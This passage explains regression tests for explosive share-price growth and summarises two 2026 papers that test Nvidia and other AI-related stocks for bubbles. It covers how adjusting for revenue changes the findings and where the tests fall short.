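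Two other papers from 2026 do run a test. Both look for prices that grow explosively, using a regression that in its simplest form is:

change in price = α + β × previous price

An ordinary share price moves more or less at random, so β is about zero. If β is positive, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. For example, if α is zero and β is 0.02 a month, a $100 share tends to gain $2 in a month and a $200 share tends to gain $4. Researchers usually run this test on the logarithm of the price, and repeat it over many periods because nobody knows when a bubble would have begun.

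*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) tested share prices for explosive growth. Nvidia scored 4.16, and an ordinary share would score above 2.66 only 1% of the time. Microsoft showed a weaker sign and Alphabet a weaker one still, while Amazon and Meta showed none. The paper then estimated what each share should have cost given the company's revenue and research spending, and tested the difference between that estimate and the actual price. Nvidia's score fell to 1.53, which is unremarkable, and the signs for Microsoft and Alphabet also disappeared. Those for Apple and Tesla remained.

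The other paper, *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), uses a related method and dates a bubble in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024. It also finds bubbles in the chip makers TSMC and Micron that began in the autumn of 2025 and were still going when the data ended. Such a label does not rule out later gains. Nvidia's shares rose far above their 2024 prices the following year, so an investor who sold in September 2024 because the bubble had ended would have missed that gain.

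The adjustment for revenue explains much of the disagreement about Nvidia, because its sales rose explosively along with its share price. Wang and Chen also note that these tests cannot by themselves distinguish a bubble from a business that is growing that fast. However, the researchers fitted their formula to the same years they then tested, so it may have treated part of a bubble as normal.

The adjustment also takes the company's revenue for granted. Nvidia's sales are largely its customers' spending on data centres, and telecoms equipment makers also had excellent sales until the carriers stopped buying. A test that accepts Nvidia's revenue as a measure of its value can show that the share price is in line with the building boom, but not whether the boom will pay for itself, which depends on what the end customers are willing to pay.
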